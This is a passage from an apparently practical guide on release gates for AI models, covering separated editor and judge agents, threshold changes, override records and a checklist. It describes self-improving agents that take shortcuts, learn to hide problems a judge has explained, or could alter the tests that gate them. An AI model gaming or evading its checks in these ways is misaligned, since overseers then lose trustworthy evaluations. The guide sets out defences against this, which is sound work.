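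On a set of questions about telecoms networks, the full system raised accuracy from 43.4% to 86.9%. Without the check for cheating, it reached only 80.1%, so blocking shortcuts seems to have led to better edits. Other parts mattered more; accuracy fell to 57.8%, for example, when the editing agent could no longer compare failed attempts with successful ones. Jiang and colleagues did not test a version in which one agent both edits and judges, so their results don't show whether separating those roles helps.

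The case for separation rests more on common sense, and on examples such as GPT-4o, where training and the final test relied on the same kind of feedback. Separate agents are also not fully independent if the judge explains its objections to the editor, because the editor can then fix the problem or learn to hide it. The gate should therefore include some tests whose results the editor never sees, and its code should be stored where the editor cannot change it.

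The team should keep its thresholds under version control, with the date, author and reason for each change. A new threshold should apply from the next candidate on. Before adopting it, the team can replay past decisions to see which would have come out differently. If the only difference is that a recently rejected model the team favoured would have passed, someone should ask why the threshold is being changed.

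People will sometimes override the gate, and occasionally they will be right. The team should record who overrode it, the gate's verdict, the reason for ignoring it, and what result would prove the override wrong. It should also record cases like GPT-4o, in which managers followed the numbers and set aside the testers' judgment. After a year, the team can use these records to count how often its testers, managers and metrics were right, although keeping them doesn't prevent mistakes.

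Test cases become less useful as developers and self-improving agents learn from them. New questions for Maiorano's gate came from real use by staff, failures the gate had caught and newly invented attacks. The candidate and the incumbent should both be tested on every new question, because scores on different sets of questions are not comparable.

*Removing a dimension* requires more evidence than a high correlation between two scores. They may have agreed so far only because nothing has yet gone wrong with one of them. Merging them is safe if they come from the same measurement, as in Maiorano's gate. A score that never changes may still be worth keeping, as long as the team checks that a deliberately broken version would change the score.

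*Adding a dimension* makes sense after an incident that the existing scores missed, or when several testers raise the same concern. The new score can start as a diagnostic while the team checks it against human judgement and measures the incumbent on it. It should be able to block a release only after both steps are done, unless the harm is so serious that waiting would be reckless.

### A short checklist

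- Write down the role, limit and margin of every dimension before testing a candidate.
- Put the incumbent and a deliberately broken version through the gate first.
- Test the complete candidate, with all its changes and the harness it will use.
- Measure cost and latency on copied traffic, with simulated tools for any action that cannot be undone.
- Give every hold an owner, a deadline and a list of missing evidence.
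- Turn testers' unexplained doubts into a test before launch.
- Check that the gain will repay the cost of switching before the next model arrives.
- Keep the old version ready to run, and practise the rollback.
- Keep the tests, the limits and the record out of reach of whoever proposes the candidate.
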